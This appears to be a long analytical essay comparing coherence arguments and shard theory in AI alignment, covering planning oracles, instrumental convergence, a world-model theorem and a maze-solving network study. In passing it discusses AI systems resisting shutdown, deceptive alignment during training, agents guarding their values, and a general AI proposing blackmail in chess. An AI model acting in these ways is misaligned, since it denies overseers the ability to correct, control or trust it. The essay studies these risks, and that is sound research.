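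Soares therefore describes a reasoner as a compressed plan, in which "do some science and digest the results" stands in for all those branches. He concludes that an oracle faced with a hard enough task has four possible responses. It can fail to find a plan, run out of time or memory, propose a plan that involves running a reasoner, or ask for new observations at every step and give only the next action. The first two are useless. People have to make sure the reasoner is safe in the third case and the oracle is safe in the fourth.

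Some commenters tested this on chess by asking whether a superhuman oracle could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. One suggested looking for lines of play in which his replies are predictable. A commenter found an opening in which the most common replies to the first six moves had frequencies of 73, 72, 83, 100, 55 and 85 per cent in past games. The beginner would stay within that line for all six moves only about 20 per cent of the time, and a typical game lasts around 30 moves. The person who suggested the approach gave it up. This supports Soares, because chess is much less chaotic than most of the world. He allows, however, that a very large amount of fast trial and error might cure cancer without a reasoner.

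His argument counts against the hope that an AI that only writes plans will be safe. But it also weakens the idea that the task argument makes internals irrelevant. If most successful plans consist largely of instructions to run a reasoner, then how dangerous a plan is depends on what that reasoner will do, so we still have to ask about internals, but the reasoner's instead of those of the oracle that wrote the plan.

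### Soares on wanting

Soares makes a related argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He observes that the AI systems of the time were poor at long projects, such as large feats of engineering, and didn't seem to want much. He claims that these are more or less the same fact, so systems that get better at long projects will also come to want things.

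He means wanting in the behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk as if it had goals, without claiming to know what went on inside it. Long projects require this persistence because something always goes wrong, and a system that switched to a new target at every obstacle wouldn't reliably reach its original one.

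This creates some difficulty for influences that depend on context. Suppose the woman with the dogs and the diamonds decides to open a dog shelter in her new city, which will take three years of permits and building work. If she thinks about dogs only when she sees one, she will probably give up at the first long delay. She needs something that keeps reminding her of the project, such as a diary or an impatient business partner. A network made of shards would likewise need some influence that stayed active throughout the project. But keeping one target in view for three years requires much less than strong coherence. She can do it without fixing an exchange rate between dogs and diamonds, and she can still change her mind about jewellery.

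Soares adds that the goal needn't be the one the developers trained for. Early humans acted as though they wanted to spread their genes, but the invention of birth control showed that they had been pursuing good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. He expects an AI's goals to be "a tangled web of correlates" of whatever its training rewarded. Much the same could be said of shards as Udell and Turner describe them. So even if long tasks force a system to want something, its internals and training history still affect what it wants.

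His last step is that a system skilled at removing obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle. A reviewer of the essay agrees that skill at long tasks and wanting go together but sees three ways to avoid this outcome. An AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and integrity could win when the two conflict. Its developers could build the want to finish the project so that treachery never looks attractive. Or people could keep themselves in the loop and avoid building fully autonomous systems. The reviewer thinks all three are difficult, and faults the essay for discussing none of them. The first option is close to shard theory's picture of influences that bargain.

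### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks Soares overstates the connection. A system may be good at answering "which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. Someone could test this by asking it about Y instead. If it then works just as well towards Y, its users can control what it "wants" by changing the question.

Language models with tools already find ways around obstacles when asked to achieve something. Christiano argues that if this counts as wanting, these models already want things, which is hard to reconcile with Soares's starting observation that they don't. People who made that observation mostly meant that the models had no preferences about their own training and none that were coherent over time. Arguments for AI risk also assume that people can't easily control or test what a system wants. Christiano thinks Soares's argument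 is persuasive mostly because it switches between these definitions of wanting.

One reply is to leave loss of control out of the definition of "wanting" and ask separately how visible and controllable an AI's wants will be. This is a sensible way to use the word, but it concedes Christiano's main point. A system that wants something in this sense will resist shutdown only if it keeps its target when its users ask for something else, including when they ask it to stop. Success at a long task that nobody interrupts doesn't show whether the system would keep its target in those cases.

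Another participant imagines an AI with six months to achieve an objective, during which a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. The AI might care only about the next rating, but it would still achieve the objective. In the behaviourist sense, then, the AI and the rater together want the objective, although perhaps no part of the AI does. Companies may work similarly, though someone pointed out that their employees do want to please their bosses. Nobody in the discussion could say how much worse an AI trained like this would perform than one trained on the final result.

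Christiano expects more powerful systems to want things. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many contexts is especially likely to want reward, or something that consistently goes with it. Shard theorists would dispute that, because they consider reward a poor guide to what an agent pursues. But both agree that whether a system becomes goal-directed depends on its training and not just on the length of the task.

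### Turner on goals and plans

Alex Turner, whose doctoral research was on instrumental convergence, argues that everyone who claims that danger lies in the space of plans also assumes something about the AI's "psychology". By this he means anything that affects how the AI computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and methods of search.

He first separates a thesis about goals from a thesis about plans, which people often confuse. According to instrumental convergence, most goals give an AI reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power. Bensinger's claim about whole-brain emulation is instead that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Turner calls this thesis success-conditioned convergence.

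Instrumental convergence depends on how an agent turns its goals into actions, as well as on its environment. Suppose a robot at a junction has one room on its left and three on its right, and receives a random ranking of the four. If it goes to its favourite, it will turn right three times out of four, because each room is equally likely to be the favourite. The same is true if it goes to the room it ranks last. But a robot that ignores its ranking and always turns left has no such tendency. Turner has proved much more general results of this kind, for agents that choose the best option and for agents that settle for one that is good enough, but all of them still depend on how the agent acts on its goals.

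The claim that most successful plans are dangerous depends on how one weights the plans, although success-conditioned convergence seems to avoid this problem because it is defined only in terms of success. Bensinger weights plans by length, and someone else might weight them all equally. Turner argues that either choice amounts to an assumption about which plans an AI will think of and select. An AI that hates lying would choose different plans from the same list than an AI that hates people.

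Turner accepts that reality limits the options. If a hallway leads through one-way doors to apples at one end and bananas at the other, nobody with a minute to spare can eat both, however clever their plan. Reality also determines what safety costs. The usual name for this cost is the alignment tax, and for a given task it can be written as

alignment tax = (highest chance of success of any plan) − (highest chance of success of any safe plan).

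Suppose the best plan for inventing whole-brain emulation would kill people and has a 90 per cent chance of working, while the best safe plan has a 60 per cent chance. The tax is 30 percentage points. An AI that cares only about success will choose the harmful plan, and one that considers only safe plans will accept the lower chance. Turner distinguishes three cases:

- If no safe plan can succeed, the tax is as high as it can be and the danger really is in the task. His example is the task of torturing everyone forever.
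- If safe plans are easy to find and work just as well, any danger comes from the way the AI selects plans.
- In between, reality sets the tax and the AI's psychology determines whether it pays. An honest AI with an imperfect safety filter might reject a dangerous plan and keep looking for a safe one.

One could reply that developers will deploy systems that care only about success because such systems make more money, but Turner points out that this is an argument about economic competition and needs its own support. He would accept the weaker conjecture that training hard for success produces systems that select dangerous plans by default, largely because unsafe plans are so common. He also says he isn't arguing that advanced AI will be safe.

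This reply is convincing against the slogan that the danger is in the task. It is less damaging to Bensinger's full argument, because he states T4 explicitly. Straight after discussing the random plan, he separately claims that current methods are on track to produce systems more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. He says that machinery in the AI would prevent this if it drew from a much narrower set of plans that are still powerful but far less dangerous. So he and Turner agree that the selection of plans matters and disagree about what training will produce.

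Bensinger defends T4 by arguing that a system needn't be human to predict humans well, just as it needn't be a cloud to predict clouds. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI trained on human writing will plan as people do, but it doesn't show that the AI's plans will resemble a random draw. Shard theory offers a different account of where plans come from. In Pope's example of the burning building, causing an explosion that throws the mother clear would count as a successful plan, but people don't think of it because of their values.

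### How rare safe plans would have to be

The risk of harm depends both on which plans would succeed and on how the AI selects among them. Suppose 1,000 plans would succeed at a task and 950 of them are harmful. An AI that picks one at random will do harm 95 per cent of the time. If a filter first removes 99 per cent of the harmful plans and none of the safe ones, about 9.5 harmful plans and 50 safe ones remain, so a random pick is harmful about 16 per cent of the time (9.5/59.5).

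If only one plan in a million is safe, a better filter barely reduces the risk of choosing a harmful one. A filter that removes 99.9 per cent of the harmful plans still leaves about 1,000 of them for each safe one, so the risk is still about 99.9 per cent.

| Safe plans among those that succeed | No filter | Filter removes 99% of harmful plans | Filter removes 99.9% of harmful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
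| 50 in 1,000 | 95% harmful | 16% harmful | 2% harmful |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% harmful | 91% harmful | 50% harmful |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9999% harmful | 99.99% harmful | 99.9% harmful |

The bottom row supports Wentworth and Bensinger's view. When safe plans are rare enough, a fairly careful AI is nearly as dangerous as a careless one, so the contents of the list matter a great deal. Turner can point out that every figure assumes the AI picks plans at random. An AI that considered the 50 safe plans first and stopped at the first one it liked would never do harm, even with no filter and 950 harmful plans on the list. Nobody knows the proportion of safe plans for any real task.

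Adding filters helps only if they miss different harmful plans. In the bottom row, two independent filters that each remove 99.9 per cent of the harmful plans would leave about one harmful plan for each safe one, and a third would reduce the risk to about 0.1 per cent. If all three missed the same plans, the second and third would remove nothing more. In the dialogue, Arnold also worries that an oracle trained to produce plans that look reasonable might learn to produce harmful plans that look reasonable. The harmful plans that reached the filter would then no longer be a random sample of all harmful plans.

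Commenters on the dialogue argued at length about whether rarity is a serious obstacle at all. One researcher measured rarity in bits of selection, each of which halves the set of plans. Finding a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits and finding a one-in-ten-billion plan takes about 33, which he didn't consider a difference in kind. He proposed training a network to imitate human judgements of plans, then rewarding the AI for plans that the network classes as approved.

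His critic asked where the first approved plan would come from. If a person needs ten hours to judge each plan and one in a million is safe, finding one by random sampling would take more than 1,100 years of work. The researcher answered that people can compare bad plans with one another. In an earlier experiment that taught an AI to do a backflip, people judged which of two attempts looked more like a backflip, so the AI could improve long before it succeeded. The critic agreed that comparisons help but doubted that they help enough. A Go program might beat an expert system once in 100,000 games, but those rare wins may not be enough to produce a program that wins half the time. The researcher thought a realistic task might need between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, and still expected the obstacles to be engineering and cost.

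The two disagreed about whether training can change which plans an AI tends to produce. If it can, the proportion of safe plans on the full list is weak evidence about the plans a trained system will produce. If it can't, the random pick is a fair model and the bottom row of the table is the worrying one.

### Ngo's substitution test

Ngo tested the argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. The argument clearly fails for beating a grandmaster at chess, since chess programs do that without harming anyone. Ngo thinks it very likely fails for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, and guesses that it fails for solving the Riemann hypothesis. He is willing to grant that it works for taking over the galaxy. The tasks between those last two are founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar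 company, taking over the USA and solving the alignment problem. The argument has the same structure for every task, so that structure can't explain why it would work for curing cancer but not for chess.

One commenter answered that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, whereas starting a large company is hard and entangled. Ngo found this reasonable but asked why the danger should begin at that level rather than at tasks half or ten times as tricky. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but thought that building a company that has to sell a real product in a crowded industry should be above it. That needs an AI that can outwit the company's competitors, and such an AI isn't far from realising that it could outwit people in general. An algorithm that is very good at trading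 shares, by contrast, might build a billion-dollar company fairly safely.

In other replies, people questioned whether even chess is safe. A chess program is harmless because its programmers could completely describe the board and what counts as winning, so it never considers anything else. A general AI asked for the plan most likely to win might advise its user to ask a grandmaster opponent how his trip to Madrid went, to hint at knowledge of his affair. This is a good reason to be wary of general systems, but it supports Turner more than Wentworth, because the task is the same in both cases and only the general system considers blackmail.

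Ngo agreed that a highly agentic AI would misbehave when given almost any task. But he asked how agentic the first AI able to do a particular task would have to be. Humans took over the world before they solved the Riemann hypothesis, and he thinks this is because evolution shaped them for something more like conquest than mathematics. An AI trained mainly on science might do groundbreaking research while it was still bad at seizing power. A commenter objected that the human order of events proves little, since humans may have been less interested in the Riemann hypothesis.

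In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky conceded that an AI could plausibly prove the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers, by combining a vast stock of shallow patterns with a very deep search, without becoming dangerous. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. Science worried him more, because a scientist forms hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment is already a kind of planning. He accepted that it would be safer to have an AI analyse observations it had no part in producing, such as data from a particle collider, but he couldn't see how that would be enough either.

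Ngo then described an AI that does excellent experimental work for a few days but loses track of what it is doing after a few weeks, because nobody trained it to work for longer. Yudkowsky answered that limits set by training may not hold. He recalled a language model that was trained to attend to about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time but turned out to handle about 4,000. Ngo said a tenfold increase didn't surprise him and a hundredfold one would surprise him a little. This example is about how much text a model can use, so it doesn't settle whether an AI's goals would also extend beyond their training.

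## Where each theory makes claims about the other's level

Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about whether training could keep an AI's planning short-range, which is a question about its internals. According to P1, coherence arguments don't cover internals, and according to P3, shard theory covers only internals. But writers on both sides often make claims about the other level, so we can't rely on either premise until we check it against what they assert.

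### Inner parts that resemble consequentialism

In the 2021 debate, Ngo suggested that when a cat catches a mouse, the consequentialist part happens somewhere between its visual cortex and its motor cortex. Yudkowsky answered that the whole cat is a simple consequentialist, because it gets similar results when its circumstances vary. He didn't think the cat had one obvious component that searched for ways to catch mice. When it misses a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and next time the adjusted parts respond by something like looking up a pattern. Past hunts have shaped these responses so that they all work towards catching the mouse. He warned that someone who inspected the neurons one by one for consequentialism might not find any.

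Here the best-known defender of coherence arguments makes a claim about internals, and that claim is close to shard theory's account of how reinforcement builds many separate responses.

Yudkowsky went further when Ngo suggested that following rules for their own sake is a natural way for minds to work. Yudkowsky thought that if this were true, bureaucracies and books of regulations would be much more efficient than they are. One reader objected that rulebooks work surprisingly well and that most people are terrible at consequentialist ethics. A reply, apparently Yudkowsky's, says that people steer the future, to the extent that they do, because their inner parts combine into something that resembles consequentialism, even though people aren't perfect consequentialists. Similarly, people's beliefs are accurate because they update on evidence, even though they aren't perfect Bayesians (reasoners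 who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires).

Coherent behaviour does not require a single stored goal. In the debate, Yudkowsky compared coherence to a long calculation in arithmetic. Nobody can check each line against all the numbers, yet the conclusion is true of them because each step follows local rules. He argued that training which eliminates wasteful trades makes the small parts of a mind consistent with each other, so that together they approximately maximise a utility function, although no internal mechanism enforces consistency everywhere.

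How much this conflicts with P1 depends on what "resembles" means. Soares, in his notes on the debate, compared an effective plan to an accurate mental picture of a maze. The picture can match the maze only to the extent that the walls in it depend on observations of real walls, which Soares said should seem almost tautological. If resembling consequentialism means only that a mind's parts contribute to a result instead of cancelling out, any effective collection of shards qualifies. The claim is more substantial if it means that the parts predict outcomes and choose between them, but Yudkowsky's cat is a poor example of that.

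Yudkowsky also makes claims that fit P1. He asks people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts, but he considers it at least as dangerous as a mind with the same outputs.

Yudkowsky disagrees with shard theorists more clearly about where minds are heading. He thinks hard tasks first force the parts of a mind to stop interfering with each other, and that explicit thought about utility functions may come later. He says this process has only one endpoint, apart from some open questions in decision theory. Ngo replied that people deviate from that ideal in many ways, depending partly on the culture they grew up in, so the first AIs above human level may deviate from it too. Yudkowsky expects such deviations to start fading at around Einstein's level.

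### Ruthenis on planning for one's own values

Thane Ruthenis accepts most of shard theory but argues that it leaves out a planner. If a person's behaviour depended only on the strength of her shards, old influences would nearly always outweigh new ones. Yet someone who has eaten pork all her life may stop after reading one convincing argument that pigs are sentient. Someone trapped in a totalitarian state can work out which values the authorities want to see and display only those, suppressing her natural responses.

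Ruthenis infers that people have a mechanism that plans on behalf of all their shards. It might be a separate part of the mind that learns to propose plans the shards won't block. Or it might be a group of shards that specialise in planning, or the more advanced shards' ability to agree on a common policy.

The planner, whatever its form, has to interpret the shards before it can serve them, because many are only reflexes or apply only in certain situations. A person who loves winning has to translate that into the aim of checkmating her opponent's king when she plays chess. A man who panics at spiders could treat the panic as a reflex to get rid of or as a real dislike of spiders. Someone with strict moral habits could decide that the rules matter in themselves, or that they are useful for making people happy.

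Ruthenis concedes that none of the examples is decisive. The pork eater example seems especially weak, since she may already have a strong shard against killing, and learning that pigs are sentient would make that shard apply to pork. Shard theory can explain that without a planner. The prisoner of the totalitarian state is harder for shard theory to explain, because she has to suppress many habits at once in a situation she has never faced.

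Ruthenis's account is about internals, and it comes closer than Yudkowsky's to positing a single stored goal. The planner's final aim is always to satisfy the mind's shards. Ruthenis therefore thinks a person has a stable utility function even when her values seem to change completely. For example, someone who leaves a religion and someone who has just joined one are both trying to satisfy their own shards. But the aim is stable only because it doesn't specify what those shards favour. The states of the world it favours change with the shards, so it doesn't amount to strong coherence. Ruthenis also notes that the planner isn't always in control, since people often act on autopilot and a strong enough shard can overrule it.

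Suppose the woman with the dogs and the diamonds has such a planner when she moves to the city without kennels. If the planner turns her fondness for dogs into concern for dogs in general, she will pay for their care from a distance, as her accountant expects. If it turns the fondness into a desire for the pleasure of dogs she can see, she will spend the money on diamonds, as her sister expects. Ruthenis says there are often several valid ways to turn a shard into a value, so the account allows either forecast, even if we know that she plans explicitly for her values.

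### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about what a competent agent must have learned. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and is given a goal, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also let the agent choose between two such sequences.

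The agent needn't be perfect. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal with probability q, the agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q, where δ is its maximum failure rate. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who knows how the agent responds to each goal can calculate P with an error of at most

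√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001.

As a simplified example of the method, suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a hatch 30 per cent of the time. A researcher tells it that it will succeed if it presses a red button and the hatch then opens at most k times in 100 pulls, or if it presses a blue button and the hatch opens more than k times. A competent robot presses blue if k is 10 and red if k is 50. It switches when k is near 30, so the researcher can infer that it acts as though the chance is about 30 per cent. The observer inferred the woman's utilities from her choices between dog care and a prize draw in much the same way, but already knew the probabilities.

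The theorem concerns competence. Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't assume the von Neumann–Morgenstern rationality axioms, and that current agents violate them. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent stores a single goal, because the agent pursues whatever goal it is given.

The theorem shows that a general agent's policy carries enough information to simulate the environment. Its conclusion that general agents "contain" world models may seem to be about internals, but the method uses only the policy, so two systems with the same policy yield the same model, even if one is a giant lookup table like Block's. A further argument, perhaps from the limited size of real networks, is needed to show that a network represents the environment in some compact form and uses that representation to plan.

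Shard theory already assumes a world model, which appears in two of the core theses in Chan's list. A fairly distractible collection of shards would also meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose an agent is drawn away by diamonds so often that it succeeds only half as often as the best policy would. If that ratio holds for goals of depth 1,001, an observer can still recover a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.03. Finding a world model in a network is therefore little evidence for either picture.

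The theorem's guarantee is weaker for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101, the theorem allows an error of up to about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Such an agent may have learned nothing about that transition. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its behaviour needn't reveal anything useful about the probabilities, even if it always acts optimally. Some of the simplest shards, such as the baby's habit of reaching for a red disc, may be like this.

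In experiments, the recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, and the method worked even for agents that badly violated the theorem's assumptions. The original proof assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to settings with incomplete information and more randomness.

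### What shard theorists predict about behaviour

P3 is harder to defend than P1, because writers sympathetic to shard theory regularly predict behaviour. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod claims that we can't predict people or other animals well by assuming they have fixed final goals, and that context-dependent values explain their behaviour better. DragonGod also generalises shard theory beyond reinforcement, claiming that intelligent systems run whatever computations correlated with success during selection.

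Some of the evidence for this comes from evolution. Fear, play and friendship helped mammals to survive and reproduce, but mammals seem to value them for their own sake. DragonGod takes this as strong evidence against the idea of final goals. The example is good evidence that a selected system may not pursue what it was selected for, but weaker evidence that the system's values vary with context, because a creature could value friendship for its own sake in the same way in every context.

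The five statements that one reply to DragonGod says "can all be true" also include several predictions:

| Statement | Level |
|---|---|
| The AI agents people eventually build will naturally be goal-directed | Behaviour |
| In agents that learn, goal-directedness takes the form of shards that steer thought and action | Internals |
| As an agent becomes more coherent, its shards interfere less with one another's targets | Both, since it describes shards but implies less waste |
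| Agents tend to resolve the inconsistencies they notice, at least among things they care about a great deal | Behaviour over time |
| Even so, agents will neither need nor want to become utility maximisers in every context | Behaviour |

Only the claim that goal-directedness takes the form of shards is purely about internals. It isn't obvious why an agent that keeps resolving inconsistencies would stop before it became a maximiser everywhere, but the remaining inconsistencies may not be worth the effort of resolving. The woman made her spreadsheet because she was losing real money on dogs and diamonds. If she also loses a few pence a year through inconsistent choices about tea and biscuits, she has little reason to make another spreadsheet.

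Both sides expect agents to protect their values. On the shard account, a parent would reject a plan that would make her stop loving her children, because she judges the plan by the love she has now. Coherence arguments support a similar prediction, since a maximiser that changed its utility function would usually score worse by the old one. But an agent made of shards may be glad to lose some of its values. A man might seek treatment for a fear of spiders or a drug addiction because losing it would serve the rest of his values.

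This matters for deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that they won't change its actual goals. DragonGod thinks such a system would have to be unusually coherent, and so unusually determined to keep one goal. If so, systems with changeable values should be less prone to this kind of deception. But this inference is uncertain, because an agent could firmly guard just one of its many values.

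### DragonGod's answer and the extreme cases

DragonGod mostly approves of the five statements but has doubts about the claim that future AI agents will naturally be goal-directed, because the term covers both maximising and acting on learned heuristics, which lead to different behaviour in extreme cases. DragonGod accepts that goal-directedness comes in degrees, but thinks the maximising end is unnatural for real minds.

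The woman's fortune shows how the two could differ. Suppose dog care costs £100 a month and small diamonds have always cost her £400 each. Her accountant's function, 10 × (months of dog care) + 40 × (diamonds), gives both the same value per pound. She then receives £1 million and moves to a city where the same diamonds cost £500. If she maximises this function, she will buy 10,000 months of care, which score 100,000, rather than 2,000 diamonds, which score 80,000, and she will never buy another diamond. If her spending follows whatever catches her attention, she may spend nearly all of the money on diamonds.

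The contrast would be less extreme if each extra month of care were worth slightly less than the one before, because a maximiser might then buy some of each. DragonGod mainly argues against the idea of a simple utility function, which is also where the two procedures differ most.

One participant in the discussion doubted that utility maximisation is always the most productive way to think about coherent agents. Suppose one agent follows a strict rule to maximise expected utility, and another maximises a utility function that measures how well it obeys some other rule. Both can be coherent and both fit either description, but the first is easier to describe in terms of utility and the second in terms of rules. The participant thought that what people want from an aligned AI might also be easier to describe in other terms, so a designer who thought only about utility functions could find it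 hard to build. Someone else replied that both agents are maximisers because they consistently maximise, and that DragonGod was making a different claim, that utility maximisation won't predict real AIs especially well. Observation could refute that claim, since it is about behaviour.

DragonGod also asked a critic whether he would take a pill that turned him into a maximiser of one simple utility function. Most people presumably wouldn't, which supports the prediction that agents won't turn themselves into maximisers. But another participant pointed out that an agent who refuses the pill can still build a maximiser. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated mind directly, and that search processes such as training don't produce maximisers. The participant replied that one can always put a mind inside a loop that scores its plans by a fixed standard, and that although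 this might be inefficient and a bad idea, enough effort would make it more efficient.

This reply shows that the world could end up with a maximiser even if every agent declined to become one. A defender of strong coherence suggested that people are in this position now, and that humans never became fully coherent because building more coherent successors was quicker.

### Turner's concession

Turner accepts more of the coherence picture than DragonGod does. Someone asked him whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected utility maximiser, either because its shards agreed on a compromise or because some took over. He replied that a wide range of such minds would settle into being expected utility optimisers, but called this "a somewhat mild statement".

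He explained this with an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. If it daydreams about dogs while working, it ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds than it could have had. By its own standards, it would do better with a decision procedure that prevented this, so given time and the ability to change itself, it would adopt one. But it would judge any proposed utility function by the values it already had. If it could foresee that a function would lead it to fill the universe with tiny objects that technically counted as dogs or diamonds, it would reject that function. The function it adopted would be a rule of thumb for making efficient decisions in the situations it expected to meet.

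The questioner asked why the agent wouldn't explicitly maximise a function that fully represented both values, since this would also prevent conflicts in situations it hadn't foreseen and make it easier to merge with similar agents. Turner thought an agent wouldn't want to spend much computation on strange situations it didn't expect. The questioner also worried that shards might not be clever enough to choose a good function, and that competition could force AIs to become maximisers before they were ready.

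Turner's statement is mild only if the agent can foresee the function's bad results or is willing to abandon the function when they appear. In familiar situations, following the function makes the agent's choices more consistent but changes few of them. In a situation nobody foresaw, an agent that followed it strictly could act against its original values. An agent that treated it as a rule of thumb might ignore it there, but then the agent wouldn't be strongly coherent. Turner's agents can therefore become optimisers of his kind without becoming the global maximisers that the five statements rule out.

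Turner expects many minds with shards to arrive at a single fixed utility function that sums them up well, at least for the situations they expect to face. This is harder to reconcile with DragonGod's later claim that no such function could sum up a learning agent well, even after unlimited reflection. Both accept the same basic account of internals but disagree about how very capable systems will behave, so the account doesn't settle that question by itself.

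### Salamon's question

Yudkowsky, DragonGod and Turner mostly discuss whether minds will become expected utility maximisers. In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Anna Salamon asks whether a mind could grow into anything stable other than a VNM-agent. She uses that term for an expected utility maximiser whose utility function never changes.

Her tentative example of an alternative is an economy, which has no fixed utility function because the people in it gain and lose influence, but which can become better at getting things done. Following Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies agency, she says an economy violates the independence axiom. Suppose a farmer with £60,000 wants the town to have a park, a publican with £40,000 wants a racetrack, and the town builds whichever has more money behind it. With no risk of flooding, it builds the park. If there is a 10 per cent chance of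 a flood, the farmer first spends £30,000 on flood defences, leaving him with less than the publican, so the town gets a racetrack if it stays dry. Adding the same chance of a flood to both options has reversed the town's preference between them. The town resembles the robot whose owners bet on the weather, since its priorities depend on who has kept the most influence.

Salamon says she has no mathematical account of how an economy would protect itself from armies or thieves, but she doesn't know of one for how a VNM-agent would stop new goals from taking over parts of its own processor either. She suggests that a mind might resemble a maximiser in each situation without being one overall, much as a sphere looks flat close up.

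She also raises the possibility that people and language models act like maximisers partly because they have learned to imitate the theory. If so, a description of ideal behaviour could shape a mind's internals because the mind had read it. Someone in the discussion objected to a looser use of the theory, pointing out that the axioms constrain what an agent prefers but don't tell it how to decide. The objection supports P1 as a reading of the theorem, but an agent that tries to imitate a VNM-agent may still change how it decides.

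Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed asking instead what minds care about. He thinks any smart mind must care to some extent about the future, but that it can also care about following norms or being a certain kind of person. He says he hasn't seen a good argument that concern for the distant future will override everything else as a mind gets smarter, as some people expect.

He does think that, all else being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more effect on it than agents that also care about other things. Salamon wasn't sure they would outcompete other agents in the ordinary sense. She suggested that a mind that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might get further by creating researchers who loved mathematics in general, because it wouldn't have to supervise them closely. Most of the minds it created would then have different goals from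 its own. Her example is speculative, as is the assumption that single-minded agents will always prefer single-minded helpers.

The table sorts these claims by level and marks where they conflict.

| Claim | Who makes it | Level | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective minds work through parts whose combined shape resembles consequentialism | Apparently Yudkowsky | Internals | Only if the parts must predict and choose between outcomes, which simple shards don't do |
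| Growing coherence has a single destination | Yudkowsky | Behaviour in the limit | Yes, with DragonGod, and with Salamon if she is right |
| A planner interprets a mind's shards and tries to satisfy them | Ruthenis | Internals | None with shard theory's core, though it adds a part |
| A general agent's policy determines a world model | Richens and colleagues | Behaviour, and internals only with a further argument | None |
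| Agents protect values they have | Both sides | Behaviour | Only over which values they would give up |
| Agents won't want to become maximisers in every context | The commenter with the five statements | Behaviour | Yes, with Yudkowsky |
| No fixed utility function sums up a learning agent well, even in the limit | DragonGod | Behaviour | Yes, with Yudkowsky, and with Turner about the situations an agent expects |
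| Many shard-based minds settle into expected utility optimisers | Turner | Behaviour in the limit | Yes, with DragonGod |
| Minds may have several stable forms to grow into | Salamon | Both | Yes, with Yudkowsky's single destination |

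## Game-playing networks examined both inside and out

Disagreements like the one between DragonGod and Turner might be easier to settle with systems in which researchers have studied both the internals and the behaviour. Game-playing networks are convenient for this because the rules define success, and researchers can set up new positions, edit the network and watch what it does.

### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

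In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that another group had trained to move a mouse through mazes. Turner supervised the project. In every training maze, the cheese was somewhere in a 5-by-5 block at the top right, and the network was rewarded when the mouse reached it. Heading for the cheese and heading for the corner therefore worked about equally well in training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. Occasionally it reached neither.

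Mini and colleagues tried to predict from the layout of a maze whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. They used about 5,200 mazes with a "decision square", where the routes to the two divide. Always predicting the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, with a little over a third fewer errors. The distances were the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight line between the same two points, and the straight line from the cheese to the corner. The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese as any of these distances grew.

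The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the surprising factor. Walls block the mouse, and its training made a reward worth less the longer it took to reach, so an ideal mouse would generally consider only the number of steps. But when the number of steps was equal, this mouse was more likely to pursue cheese that was closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's drive to pursue it, much as seeing a dog brings out the woman's fondness for dogs. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because leaving that distance out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent, and in networks trained with the cheese in blocks of other sizes the effect sometimes vanished and once reversed.

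Mini and colleagues then examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes from its input. About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in those 11 with values from a different maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

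They could also redirect the mouse by raising one activation out of 32,768. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze, but places far from the route to the corner were harder to target. They measured their control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 3 per cent of the time, though it could stray and still arrive. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other circuits that respond to cheese.

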